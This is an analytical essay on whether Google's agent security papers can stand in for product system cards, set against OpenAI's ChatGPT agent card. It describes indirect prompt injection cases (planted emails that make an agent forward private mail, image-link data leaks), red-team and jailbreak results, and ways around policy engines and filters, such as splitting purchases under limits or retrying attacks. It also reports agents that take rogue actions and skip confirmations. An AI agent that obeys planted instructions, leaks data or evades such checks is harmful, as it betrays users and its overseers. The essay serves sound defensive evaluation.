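# Google's agent security papers and whether they can replace product system cards

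## What system cards and security papers are

A system card is a developer's report on the risks, defenses and test results of one released AI system, including the parts around the model. A security paper describes threats and defenses in general or across products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers one product, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser, run code and read files in a user's accounts. In the same year, Google published two security papers on AI agents and extended an older one, its Secure AI Framework, to cover agents. Someone who has to judge a Google agent, for example before giving it access to a company's mailboxes, may have little else to go on, so it matters whether these papers can replace a system card.

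### Agents and indirect prompt injection

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending email or using a browser, to reach a goal a user has set. Researchers disagree about which systems count as agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, set four tests for inclusion instead of choosing among the definitions. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps (in practice, at least three tool calls on its own), change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. Agents are harder to secure than chatbots because they can change things and so do harm directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output.

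*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes how an AI agent usually works. A language model receives a single text, called the prompt, that combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any material the agent has fetched. The model then produces a plan as calls to tools. Ordinary software carries out the calls and returns the results to the model, and this repeats until the task is done. Many agents also have a memory that keeps facts between sessions. A last layer of software formats the answer for the screen.

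*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an email assistant built on Gemini, Google's family of language models. The user asks for a summary of unread messages. The model calls the mail tool, which returns the latest messages. One is from a stranger and contains an instruction to forward the user's private mail to the stranger's address. That instruction is now in the same prompt as the user's request. If the model follows the instruction, it calls the tool that sends mail, and the software executes the call with the user's authority.

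Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker. The user is innocent, unlike in a direct injection, where the user types the malicious text, for example to make a chatbot produce forbidden content. When instructions hidden in an email make an agent send private data to an attacker, security staff call the result data exfiltration.

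Shi and colleagues also define the attack formally. In simplified notation, let *u* be the user's request, *d* the private data in the prompt and *a* the text planted by the attacker. The model *M* produces an output *y* = *M*(*u*, *d*, *a*). The attack succeeds if *y* contains a correctly formatted function call *f*(*d*) that sends the private data out. The attacker controls only *a* and does not know *d* in advance, so the best injection is the text with the highest expected success across the possible requests and private data. An attacker who finds a text that works across many inboxes can use it on many people with little extra effort.

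Shi and colleagues assume in this definition that outside software executes any function call the model generates. In a real product, the developer can add a check before the call runs, such as a prompt that asks the user to confirm before a message is sent. The formula describes an agent without such a check.

Developers need checks of that sort because current models do not reliably separate instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. Shi and colleagues report an academic consensus that better training alone will not fully solve this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes the common remedies as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The agency suggests treating the model as an "inherently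 confusable deputy", a helper that outsiders can trick into misusing its powers. On that view, much of the risk depends on which powers the developer gives the model, which is a product decision.

### Model cards and system cards

The model card is the older form of document. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each released model come with a one- to two-page record of its developer, date and version, the uses it was intended for and those it was unfit for, the data behind it, and its test results for different groups of people. Nearly all of the paper's authors gave Google addresses, so the idea came largely from inside Google. The two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Models like these take an input and return a score, so a description of the model covers much of what it will do.

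That stops being true once a model is one part of a larger system. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier, which may be used to flag harmful content in one system and to recommend posts in another. Meta's pilot card therefore described a whole system, the one that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. The research paper behind it, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), proposed that a system card give an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses people's data. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Red Hat, likens the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. A buyer can't learn about the other parts of a system from documentation that covers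 only the model.

The gap is even wider for agents, because tools, permissions, memory and confirmation prompts all belong to the product. Suppose two companies build email assistants on the same model, one that can only read mail and one that can also send it. The same planted instruction may fool the model equally often in both, but only the second assistant has a tool for forwarding the mail. The read-only assistant may still leak data in other ways. Díaz and colleagues describe an attack that gets the model to include an image link in its answer, with private data written into the web address. If the application loads the image, it sends the data with the request. Whether this works depends on how the application cleans up the model's output before displaying it, which a test of the model alone cannot show.

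Memory raises the same difficulty. An agent may store a planted instruction as if it were a fact, and the instruction can then affect later sessions unrelated to the original email. A developer can isolate the memory, let users inspect it, or disable it. OpenAI disabled it when it launched ChatGPT agent, citing prompt injection. A model card has no obvious place for that decision, because it concerns one product at one date.

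Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behavior comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model's capabilities. They also found that few developers document it. At the end of 2025, only four of the 30 agents they studied had their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

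A document's title doesn't reliably show whether it is a system card, though. OpenAI and Anthropic also use "system card" for reports on new models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* web page, which collects these documents, listed a card for the model GPT-6 Cyber next to one for the product ChatGPT Images 2.6. Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes for its Copilot products, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues count these as system cards despite the different name. They describe Google as favoring model cards together with system-level safety documents and playbooks for developers. Faulting Google for avoiding a label would be unfair, so the comparison has to be based on what a document contains.

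### Security papers and their readers

Google's oldest document in this group is the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a catalogue of AI security risks and controls. Google released it on June 8, 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models*, 2023), calling it "a conceptual framework for secure AI systems". It has always been meant for people with a system to secure. Google's *Why SAIF?* recommends it to any organization that creates AI models, products or features. Executives can use it to survey the risks, and security specialists as a technical reference. In October 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced SAIF 2.0, which adds guidance on agents.

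The agent security paper of May 2025 has much the same readership. Díaz and colleagues address their principles to "agentic product developers", and Google Cloud presents the paper as a guide for developers and security practitioners. In the abstract of *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* on Google's research site, Díaz and Olive (2025) call it an "aspirational framework" that reflects the company's current thinking and the direction of its efforts. Readers should be careful with that description, because an aspirational framework may already be in force in all of Google's agents, some of them, or none.

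The Gemini study is a different sort of security paper because it reports measurements. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) announced the study on May 20, 2025, and claimed that Gemini 2.5 was the company's most secure model family to date. Shi and colleagues ran their attacks directly on the model in a controlled environment, so their results are for the model rather than a deployed product. They note that deployed versions of Gemini have further guardrails, which change how often such attacks succeed in practice.

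| Date | Document | Published by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Secure AI Framework (SAIF) | Google | AI systems in general |
| May 2025 | Agent security paper | Google (Díaz and colleagues) | AI agents in general |
| May 2025 | Gemini study | Google DeepMind (Shi and colleagues) | Gemini models under prompt injection |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent system card | OpenAI | One product |
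| October 2025 | SAIF 2.0 | Google (Kotsovinos and Flynn) | SAIF, extended to agents |

In their security paper, Díaz and colleagues list questions for builders to consider, including "Does the agent require user confirmation before executing high-risk or irreversible actions?" Builders need that question, but customers need the answer for the agent they are being offered. OpenAI gives an answer in its system card for ChatGPT agent. It trained the agent to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and measured how often the agent does so.

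Most of the people who need such answers had no part in building the system. They include users deciding whether to connect a mailbox and companies deciding whether to buy. Mitchell and colleagues already intended model cards for policymakers and the people a model affects, as well as for engineers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues stress that an organization buying a system can add its own safeguards if it knows the system's weak points, such as a human check before an action goes ahead. Outside researchers need to know what the developer tested before they can repeat or challenge it.

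California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified one. A system card or model card that contains the required information is enough. That information includes the model's languages, its intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not tools, permissions or confirmation prompts. A company that builds a new agent on an unchanged model does not have to publish a new report under this section, so a card for the agent remains largely voluntary. Federal interest in the system around the model is also growing. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) asked for information on the security of AI agent systems and named indirect prompt injection among the novel risks.

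### What would count as a yes

A security paper could replace a system card if a reader who starts from one named Google agent could learn from it what a good card would contain. At a minimum, that means what the agent can do and with whose permissions, which defenses are active in it, how well it withstood attack, and what risk remains. This information may be spread over several documents, under any title. Google could sensibly describe a defense once, in a paper that covers many products, as long as readers can tell which products have it.

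Security recommendations are not enough to replace a product's system card. If Google advises builders to make agents ask for confirmation before sending money, a reader still has to find out whether a particular agent does so. A test result for a Gemini model supports a conclusion about a product only as far as Google explains how the two are connected. Even if the papers can't replace system cards, that would not show that Google's agents are less secure than OpenAI's. Google may be protecting its users with excellent defenses that it has never described product by product and that outsiders therefore can't check.

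## What OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent tells a reader

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and its system card on July 17, 2025. More than half of the card concerns biological weapons and other severe harms. A shorter part covers the risks specific to this product and contains most of what someone needs to decide whether to connect a mailbox. The rest is still worth reading because OpenAI argues there at length that a known risk is small enough to release the product.

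### The product and its tools

ChatGPT agent combined two earlier OpenAI products. Deep research ran long web searches and wrote reports. Operator controlled a browser on a remote computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. OpenAI added a terminal for running code and connectors for accessing services such as Google Drive. The agent ran on a new model from the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. The card does not give the new model a version number.

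Combining these tools can make an attack more harmful. An agent that only reads public web pages has little private data to leak if it encounters a planted instruction, but one that can also read the user's files has both the data and a way to send it out. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that prompt injection could do more harm in ChatGPT agent than in its earlier products. In its launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI adds that the product's overall risk is higher than Operator's, even with the new safeguards.

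The launch post also explains, as the card does not, that connectors let the agent look things up, for example in an inbox, but that the user had to log in through the agent's browser before it could act on those sites. This matters to anyone worried about an agent sending mail by itself.

### Three risks and the defenses against them

The center of the card, for a user, is a table that matches each risk to the defenses OpenAI put in place.

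| Risk | Defenses in ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Safety training, automated monitors and filters, user confirmations, Watch Mode, limits on the terminal's network access, memory switched off |
| The agent makes a mistake or fails to ask for confirmation | User confirmations, Watch Mode |
| The user asks for something harmful or forbidden | Safety training, Watch Mode |

Several of these are product settings, which no test of the model would reveal. With memory off, an injected instruction could not extract what ChatGPT had stored about the user. The terminal could make only GET requests, which fetch something from a server, and only to download images or certain datasets, such as commonly used government ones. This blocks the most direct way to upload a stolen file. Data can still leave inside a web address, as in the image-link attack that Díaz and colleagues describe,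 so the protection depends largely on which addresses the terminal may contact, and the card does not list them.

Watch Mode applied when the agent used its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as an email or bank account. It paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. This check can show that a user is present, but not that they are paying attention.

OpenAI describes all three settings as they stood "at launch" and writes that it may revisit them. It also says that its list of defenses against prompt injection is incomplete because attackers are trying to get around them. So a reader learns of several defenses that were active on one date, and that there were others.

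OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page describes further settings that companies needed. The agent was off by default for enterprise customers, and an administrator could limit it to certain staff and apps. The compliance logs recorded conversations with the agent but not its individual actions, a gap that a company would want to know about before it had to investigate a leak.

### What the tests measured

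The card gives figures for most of the defenses that depend on the model's behavior. Alongside some of them, it gives results for two versions of Operator, one running on a model based on GPT-4o and the other on a model based on o3.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions, text browser | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
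| Resists theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Resists theft of data it would have to fetch | 67% | 75% | 58% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 91.0% | 92.1% | 90.8% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 98% | 92% |

The 99.5% comes from synthetic web pages containing irrelevant instructions or attempts at data exfiltration. For the visual browser, OpenAI used scenarios from red teaming, and the agent ignored the instructions in 95% of them. Alone, these results make the problem look nearly solved.

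The agent did much worse when the attacker was after private data. It resisted 78% of attacks when the data was already in the conversation, but only 67% when it had to take actions to fetch the data first. About one attack in three got past the model in the second case, so the model can't be the only defense. A third of users would not necessarily lose data, though, because most web pages contain no attack and the test cases were deliberately difficult.

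On that last test, ChatGPT agent did worse than the product it replaced, with 33% of attacks getting past the model, compared with 25% for Operator on o3. Three other results in the table are also worse, and the largest drop is in refusals of financial tasks. OpenAI prints the old figures next to the new ones but does not discuss these declines. It does discuss one elsewhere in the card. The agent correctly answered 91.4% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, against 95.4% for o3 with browsing, and OpenAI suggests that flaws in the answer key were partly to blame. Still, a customer moving from Operator could learn from the table, though not from the launch post, that the new model was more likely to give up their data under attack.

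OpenAI does not give the number of cases in these tests, so it is uncertain whether the declines are real or due to chance. If each product was tested on 100 separate cases, an eight-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases each, the eight-point gap would almost certainly not be chance, but the gap between 78% and 80% still could be.

A larger limit is that the injection results cover, in OpenAI's words, "only the model's behavior, not our full end-to-end stack". In the product, monitors and confirmations could still stop an attack that had fooled the model. If the monitors stopped nine in ten of those attacks, an attacker would succeed in about 3% of the fetching cases instead of 33%. If they stopped half, the figure would be about 17%. The card has no results for the injection monitors, so a reader can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

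The confirmation figure measures recall. The agent asked the user first for 91.0% of the actions that required it to ask. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The agent did better on the most serious actions, asking every time before completing a financial transaction or changing permissions on a document, and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. Most of the omissions must therefore have involved less serious actions.

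OpenAI also manually tested whether the agent would mistakenly share sensitive data, for example by typing it into an online form. The agent passed all eight tests, but eight is very few. An agent that failed 30% of the time would still have about a one in 17 chance of passing them all.

The last row of the table covers tasks the agent was supposed to refuse even when the user wanted them done, such as transferring money between accounts. The agent refused 89% of these, compared with 98% for Operator on o3. A confirmation prompt gives some protection against an accidental transfer, but none when the policy is to refuse and the user is happy to click "yes".

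### Outside testers and the biology decision

OpenAI had outsiders attack the product in two areas, prompt injection and biological risk, but it discloses much less about the prompt injection tests. For these, it says that "several organizations" specializing in cybersecurity tested the agent, focusing on techniques for stealing data. It does not name the organizations or give the number of attacks, the success rate or the fixes that followed. It says details would give future attackers a roadmap. That is a good reason to withhold the text of an attack, but a weaker one for withholding the testers' names or a count of what they found, both of which OpenAI published for biology.

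OpenAI tested the model's biology capabilities extensively because it treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this model could, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution because its previous models had been close to the threshold and this one was somewhat better. It judged the model about level with o3 in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and below the High threshold in both.

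SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organization, chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that would not refuse requests. They saw substantial benefits for people with laboratory experience, such as graduate students, but thought beginners would still lack practical skills. They also found errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

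OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated checks. A fast classifier flags biology-related content and passes it to a reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see it. The model by itself gave safe responses to 87.9% of prompts that biology experts wrote to get around its training. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a set chosen to be difficult. These tests used different material, so multiplying the figures would not give the failure rate of the whole system. The card has no comparable layer-by-layer figures for prompt injection.

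OpenAI also let people attack the combined system. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates used a pre-release version and made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours on the product and found three ways past some of the layers but none past all of them. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could be a single point of failure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found seven universal attacks, which work across many different requests, and OpenAI patched them all.

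OpenAI also tested whether a pre-release version of the agent helped people with no background in biology answer questions about producing two dangerous substances. Participants answered once with ordinary search tools and once with the agent as well. With the agent, average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin, a plant toxin, and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, so it is good evidence against a large benefit but could have missed a small one.

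OpenAI uses all this to argue for release. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to question the agent for weeks or months and would need a reliable way around the safeguards, which would be hard to find. The company expected to ban users who tried to find one and to fix any method that became public. It then lists the remaining risks, such as disagreement among experts over what to restrict and harmful text that appears briefly before the system blocks an answer, and explains why it accepts each. A skeptic can dispute the steps in this argument. For instance, a banned user might open another account, although OpenAI writes that it has measures against this. OpenAI gives no comparable argument for prompt injection. It describes the danger and the defenses but does not explain why a model that failed a third of the fetching tests was safe enough to release with those defenses.

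### The earlier card for Operator

Some of the missing information appears in OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025), which covers a less capable product. It groups the risks similarly, by whether the user, the model or the website is at fault. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the model 100 tasks like those it expected from users and counted 13 harmful errors. Eight were easy to undo. The other five included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

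OpenAI tested Operator against prompt injection with 31 scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. The attacks succeeded in 62% of scenarios with no defenses, 47% when OpenAI only added instructions to the prompt, and 23% against the final version. OpenAI also tested the separate monitor that checked the screen and paused the agent when it detected a possible attack. The monitor caught all but one of 77 attacks and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. These attacks came from red-teaming sessions, and OpenAI had raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% within a day of new discoveries in one session, so the result is probably a better guide to known attacks than to new ones. Even so, a reader of the Operator card can form a rough idea of how the model and monitor worked together. OpenAI also names the outside testers.

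OpenAI kept that documentation up to date for a while. In March 2025 it added a section on the risks of offering Operator's model to outside developers, who could change its standing instructions and run it outside a browser. In May, OpenAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3 and published a five-page addendum with new results. Susceptibility to the injection scenarios fell from 23% to 20%, or about one scenario if the test still had 31. According to the addendum, the monitor, which OpenAI calls the primary layer of defense, had not changed.

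The o3 version has a confirmation rate of 94% in the addendum and 92.1% in the July card. The GPT-4o version's rate is also lower in the July card. OpenAI does not explain the difference, though it may have changed the test in between. Comparing products within one table is safer than comparing them across cards.

### After the launch

OpenAI did not update the July card in the same way. According to its September post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the released product in July and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. They could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent had access to in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked them. It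 then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This test of the whole product uncovered an attack that could not have been found by testing the model alone, because it also needed flaws in the ordinary software. The result is public, to OpenAI's credit, but it is not in the card. In late August 2026, OpenAI still had the card online under its original date, with no note of any revision.

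OpenAI introduced another agent, ChatGPT Work, on July 9, 2026, and by September OpenAI's help page listed ChatGPT agent as no longer available. The same page still referred readers to the system card for information on defenses against prompt injection. OpenAI had added a notice to the launch post marking it as outdated, and could easily have added one to the card.

Later changes to the product are hard to reconstruct. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes have only two entries, one for the launch and one for the extension to enterprise and education customers three weeks later. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, by Staufer and colleagues, lists GPT-5.1 and other newer models, as well as access to chat history and stored memories. It also notes, citing the card, that memory was off at launch. Perhaps OpenAI turned memory on later, or perhaps the entry describes ChatGPT in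 general. The card can't be used to determine which, because it describes the product only as it was on one day in July.

### Seven questions for any agent's documentation

The useful parts of the card, and the gaps in it, suggest seven questions that a system card for an agent should answer.

1. Which product and version does the document cover? During SecureBio's tests the agent apparently changed, and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long series of actions. Its scores fell. Results belong to a version, even when the product's name stays the same.
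2. Which risks does it cover? For an agent these should include prompt injection, the agent's own mistakes and misuse by the user.
3. Which defenses are switched on in this product?
4. How well did the defenses perform, and did the developer test the model alone or the whole product?
5. Who tested it from outside the company, and what did they find?
6. What risk remains, and why did the developer consider it acceptable to release the product?
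7. Does the developer update the document when the product changes?

The scores below are for the ChatGPT agent card by itself.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product and version | Yes | Names the product, launch date and tools, though the model has no version number |
| 2. Risks | Yes | Covers injection, mistakes, misuse and severe harms |
| 3. Active defenses | Yes | Lists specific settings at launch, with some defenses withheld |
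| 4. Performance | Partly | Injection results are for the model only, without the number of cases; biology results also cover the monitors and the product |
| 5. Outside testing | Partly | Names and findings for biology, neither for injection |
| 6. Remaining risk | Partly | A full argument for biology, none for injection |
| 7. Updates | No | No revision after the CAISI findings or the product's retirement |

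A reader who also read the launch post, the help page and the September post would learn more about outside testing and find out that the product is no longer available. They still wouldn't find results for the injection monitors or a reason for accepting the injection risk.

OpenAI published these injection results for a model without testing the finished product, and it is fair to hold Google to the same standard. Google would meet it by publishing a model's injection results, as long as readers could tell which product used the model and which other defenses were active in it.

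## Google's agent security principles and the Secure AI Framework

Google's two most general documents on agents are its May 2025 security paper and the Secure AI Framework. Neither contains test results, so a customer can learn from them only which risks Google recognizes and which defenses it recommends or uses. Google sometimes recommends a defense and reports using it in the same sentence, so a customer needs to distinguish the recommendations from the reports of use.

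### What can go wrong at each stage

Díaz and colleagues follow an agent's work from the user's request to the answer on the screen and describe a security problem at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Input and perception | The agent takes in the request and material from its surroundings, such as recent documents | It mistakes text in an email or web page for a command from the user |
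| System instructions | The application joins the developer's standing instructions, the request and the fetched material into one prompt | The model loses track of which part is which |
| Reasoning and planning | The model works out a series of steps and revises it as results come in | The model misreads the goal, or planted text takes over the plan |
| Tool use | Software carries out the steps | A bad plan does real damage |
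| Memory | The agent keeps facts and preferences for later | A planted instruction survives into later sessions, or one user's data reaches another user |
| Rendering | The application formats the answer for display | The browser runs an attacker's code or loads a link that leaks data |

Planning is risky partly because an agent that works in a loop reads new material on each pass, and each pass is another chance to misunderstand the task or run into a planted instruction. Díaz and colleagues conclude that very autonomous agents with long plans carry significantly more risk and need stronger controls. They give no numbers, but if each step had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 50-step task would go wrong about 40% of the time.

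The model chooses a tool by reading its description, which a dishonest outside supplier can make deceptive. A tool from another company may also be badly built. So a developer who has secured the model and the application can still let an attacker in by adding such a tool.

Some agents also start work without a request, for example whenever a new email arrives, so the user may not be there to supervise. A confirmation prompt then protects the user only if the agent waits for an answer.

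### Rogue actions and data disclosure

Díaz and colleagues group the possible harms into rogue actions, which are agent actions that are unintended, harmful or against policy, and sensitive data disclosure, which is the unauthorized release of private information. Many attacks involve both, as when a planted instruction makes an agent email someone's files to a stranger.

An agent can take a rogue action even when no one is attacking it. If a user writes "email Mike about the project update", the agent may pick the wrong Mike and send him confidential material. It may also misunderstand a button on a complicated website and buy something by accident. The severity of the harm depends on what the agent has permission to do.

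Data can leak through the agent's actions or its answer. An attacker might get the agent to visit a web address that contains the data, or to hide a secret in a commit message. The image-link attack leaks data through the answer.

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent sorts risks mostly by who is at fault, while Google sorts them by what happens. OpenAI's categories are prompt injection, the agent's own mistakes and harmful requests from the user. The first two fit easily under Google's headings. Díaz and colleagues mostly leave out the third, because they treat the user as the person the agent should obey and say almost nothing about a user who wants help with fraud. That is a reasonable limit for a paper on security, but a company worried about what its own staff might do with an agent would need another source.

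### Three principles

The paper's advice starts from three principles.

**Agents must have well-defined human controllers.** The system must be able to identify who may instruct the agent and distinguish their instructions from everything else the agent reads. It should ask the user before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorizing a significant payment or changing security settings. An agent that serves a team needs its own identity and clear rules about who may see what, so that one member can't use it to reach another's files.

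In *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objects to a question Google asks builders in its paper: whether their agent can clearly distinguish trusted from untrusted input. Willison points out that no agent can do this today, so the question implies a solution that does not exist. Díaz and colleagues concede the point a little later in Google's paper.

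The principle still makes sense if it applies to the whole system instead of the model. The software around the model can track which text the user typed and which came from a web page, because it put both into the prompt. It can't make the model treat the two differently, but it can restrict what the agent may do after reading the web page.

**Agent powers must have limitations.** A research agent should not be able to change financial accounts. A general-purpose agent should have only the permissions that suit its current task, so that it can't delete files while helping with a short story. This goes further than the usual rule of least privilege, under which an administrator sets a program's minimum permissions once. Users should also be able to inspect and withdraw any authority they have given an agent, and the agent must never be able to extend its own authority.

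Willison finds the idea of changing permissions intriguing but hard to imagine working. He can think of only one method, which is to use another AI model to predict what the task requires, and an attacker could try to manipulate that model too. Google's later guidance offers a partial answer. *Focus on Agents*, the part of the Secure AI Framework that deals with agents, recommends adapting permissions to the user's query and to "trusted contextual information". If the software sets the permissions from the user's request alone, before the agent opens any email, a planted instruction comes too late to change them. But many tasks only become clear along the way. An agent asked to "deal with the messages from the landlord" may need to pay a bill, and nobody can know that until it has read the messages.

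**Agent actions and planning must be observable.** Developers should log what the agent received, which tools it called and with what parameters, what it produced and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning. They should also label each possible action, for example as reading or changing data, so that software and human reviewers can judge it. The logs will contain private data and need protection. Willison is enthusiastic about this principle, since a user who can't see what an agent is doing has little chance of noticing that someone has hijacked it. The compliance logs for ChatGPT agent would not meet the principle, because they recorded conversations but not individual actions.

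### The policy engine

The paper's most concrete proposal is the policy engine, ordinary software outside the model that allows each action an agent proposes, blocks it, or asks the user to confirm it. In Díaz and colleagues' example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500.

Suppose a web page contains a hidden instruction to buy $900 worth of gift cards, and the model proposes the purchase. The engine compares $900 with the limit and blocks it. Clever wording on the page makes no difference, because the engine does not take instructions from the page. If the attacker asks for $450 instead, the user sees a confirmation prompt, and the attack works only if the user approves.

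Díaz and colleagues don't say what happens below $100, but presumably the purchase goes through. An attacker could then ask for ten purchases of $90 and spend $900 without triggering a prompt, because the two rules in the example limit the size of each purchase but not the total loss. A further rule could cap the daily total, and the paper mentions that an engine may take earlier actions into account.

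How easily the engine can check a purchase also depends on how the agent makes it. A dedicated purchasing tool passes the price to the engine as a number. If the agent instead operates a shop's website, it proposes only a click at some point on the screen, and the engine must first determine that the click buys something and what it costs. Chuvakin (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Google Cloud's summary of the paper, describes one way to supply such information. Each action has a manifest that lists its effects, the login it requires and the types of data it handles. In Chuvakin's example, a user asks an agent to set up a virtual machine, and an injected instruction makes it try to delete every database. The engine recognizes the deletion from its manifest and blocks it. This works well when the developer knows all the actions in advance, which is easier in a cloud console than on the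 open web.

The paper's other example rule bars an agent from sending email outside the organization without the user's explicit approval if it has just processed data from a known suspicious source. Willison likes this rule because it takes account of where the agent's information came from. But it is much weaker than the rule in another 2025 paper he quotes, on design patterns for securing agents. Under that rule, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for the input to trigger any consequential action. An attacker's first email from a new address is untrusted but doesn't come from a known suspicious source, so Google's example rule wouldn't stop the agent from sending mail outside the organization after reading it.

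Engineers can test a fixed rule by proposing a purchase of $501 a thousand times and checking that the engine blocks it every time. Nobody can guarantee that a language model would do the same. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to write rules for a huge range of possible actions, and that rules capture little context. When an agent reads a document and then sends an email, it may be doing what the user asked or helping an attacker steal the document. A simple rule can't distinguish these cases because the actions are the same in both.

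Willison prefers an engine that asks users to approve only risky actions, because people who see a prompt for everything soon click "yes" to everything. The prompt also has to describe the action accurately. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a submission to the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a button labeled "Update customer record" that hides a direct change to a company's live database. Nguyen and colleagues compiled their list of threats with the help of generative AI, and this example is hypothetical but plausible. Approving a $450 purchase protects the user only if the prompt shows the seller and the goods as well as the price.

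### Defenses that use AI models

Google's second layer of defense uses AI models to detect attacks that fixed rules miss. In adversarial training, developers train the model on many examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore planted instructions. Another technique is to add a guard model, a smaller model that inspects inputs or outputs for signs of an attack, such as text in a document that reads like a command. Developers can also have a model examine the agent's plan and estimate how likely it is to cause harm. If the estimate is high, the system might send the plan to a human or have the policy engine apply stricter rules.

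These methods can use context, so a guard model could flag an odd request for the user's passwords in an email about a delivery, which a rule about email would not. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that the methods offer no guarantees, that new attacks can still fool the models and that the failures are hard to predict. They consider the methods inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

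Willison goes further and has trouble seeing why defenses without guarantees are worth adding. An attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 20 different versions of an attack has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts resemble one another, so the figure could be lower, but an attacker who learns from each failure could also raise it.

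Still, Willison's position seems too strict. The policy engine has to let the agent send some emails after reading some documents, or the agent is useless. In those cases, the options are a model-based check, a prompt to the user or no check. A filter that stops most attacks also protects people from attackers who send one crude message to a million addresses. But Willison and Google agree that such a filter can't justify giving an agent dangerous powers.

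Díaz and colleagues support both layers with continuous testing. Regression tests check that old fixes still work, and variant analysis tries modified versions of known attacks. Red teams simulate attacks, security reviewers conduct audits, and users and outside researchers report problems. Google pays outsiders for such reports through its Vulnerability Reward Program. According to Kotsovinos and Flynn, Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related issues by October 2025 and was launching a separate program for them. The sum suggests that people outside Google have found real flaws, but it doesn't show which products had them.

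### What a buyer can take from the paper

The paper contains 14 good guiding questions. Besides the one about confirming irreversible actions, Díaz and colleagues ask how an agent isolates the memories of different users, what stops a stored injection from causing lasting harm, and whether users can revoke permissions. They don't answer any of the 14 for a Google product, so customers have to ask Google themselves.

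Shostack + Friends Blog's *Google's approach to AI Agents* reviews the paper more favorably. The post is part of a series on threat models, which are structured accounts of what could go wrong in a system and what to do about it. The reviewer treats the paper as a high-level threat model and a template that builders can fill in for their own agents, and also recommends it to people considering Google's agent technology. In the reviewer's view, a published threat model helps buyers choose a supplier, examine its security decisions, and work out which protections they must add and which they can skip.

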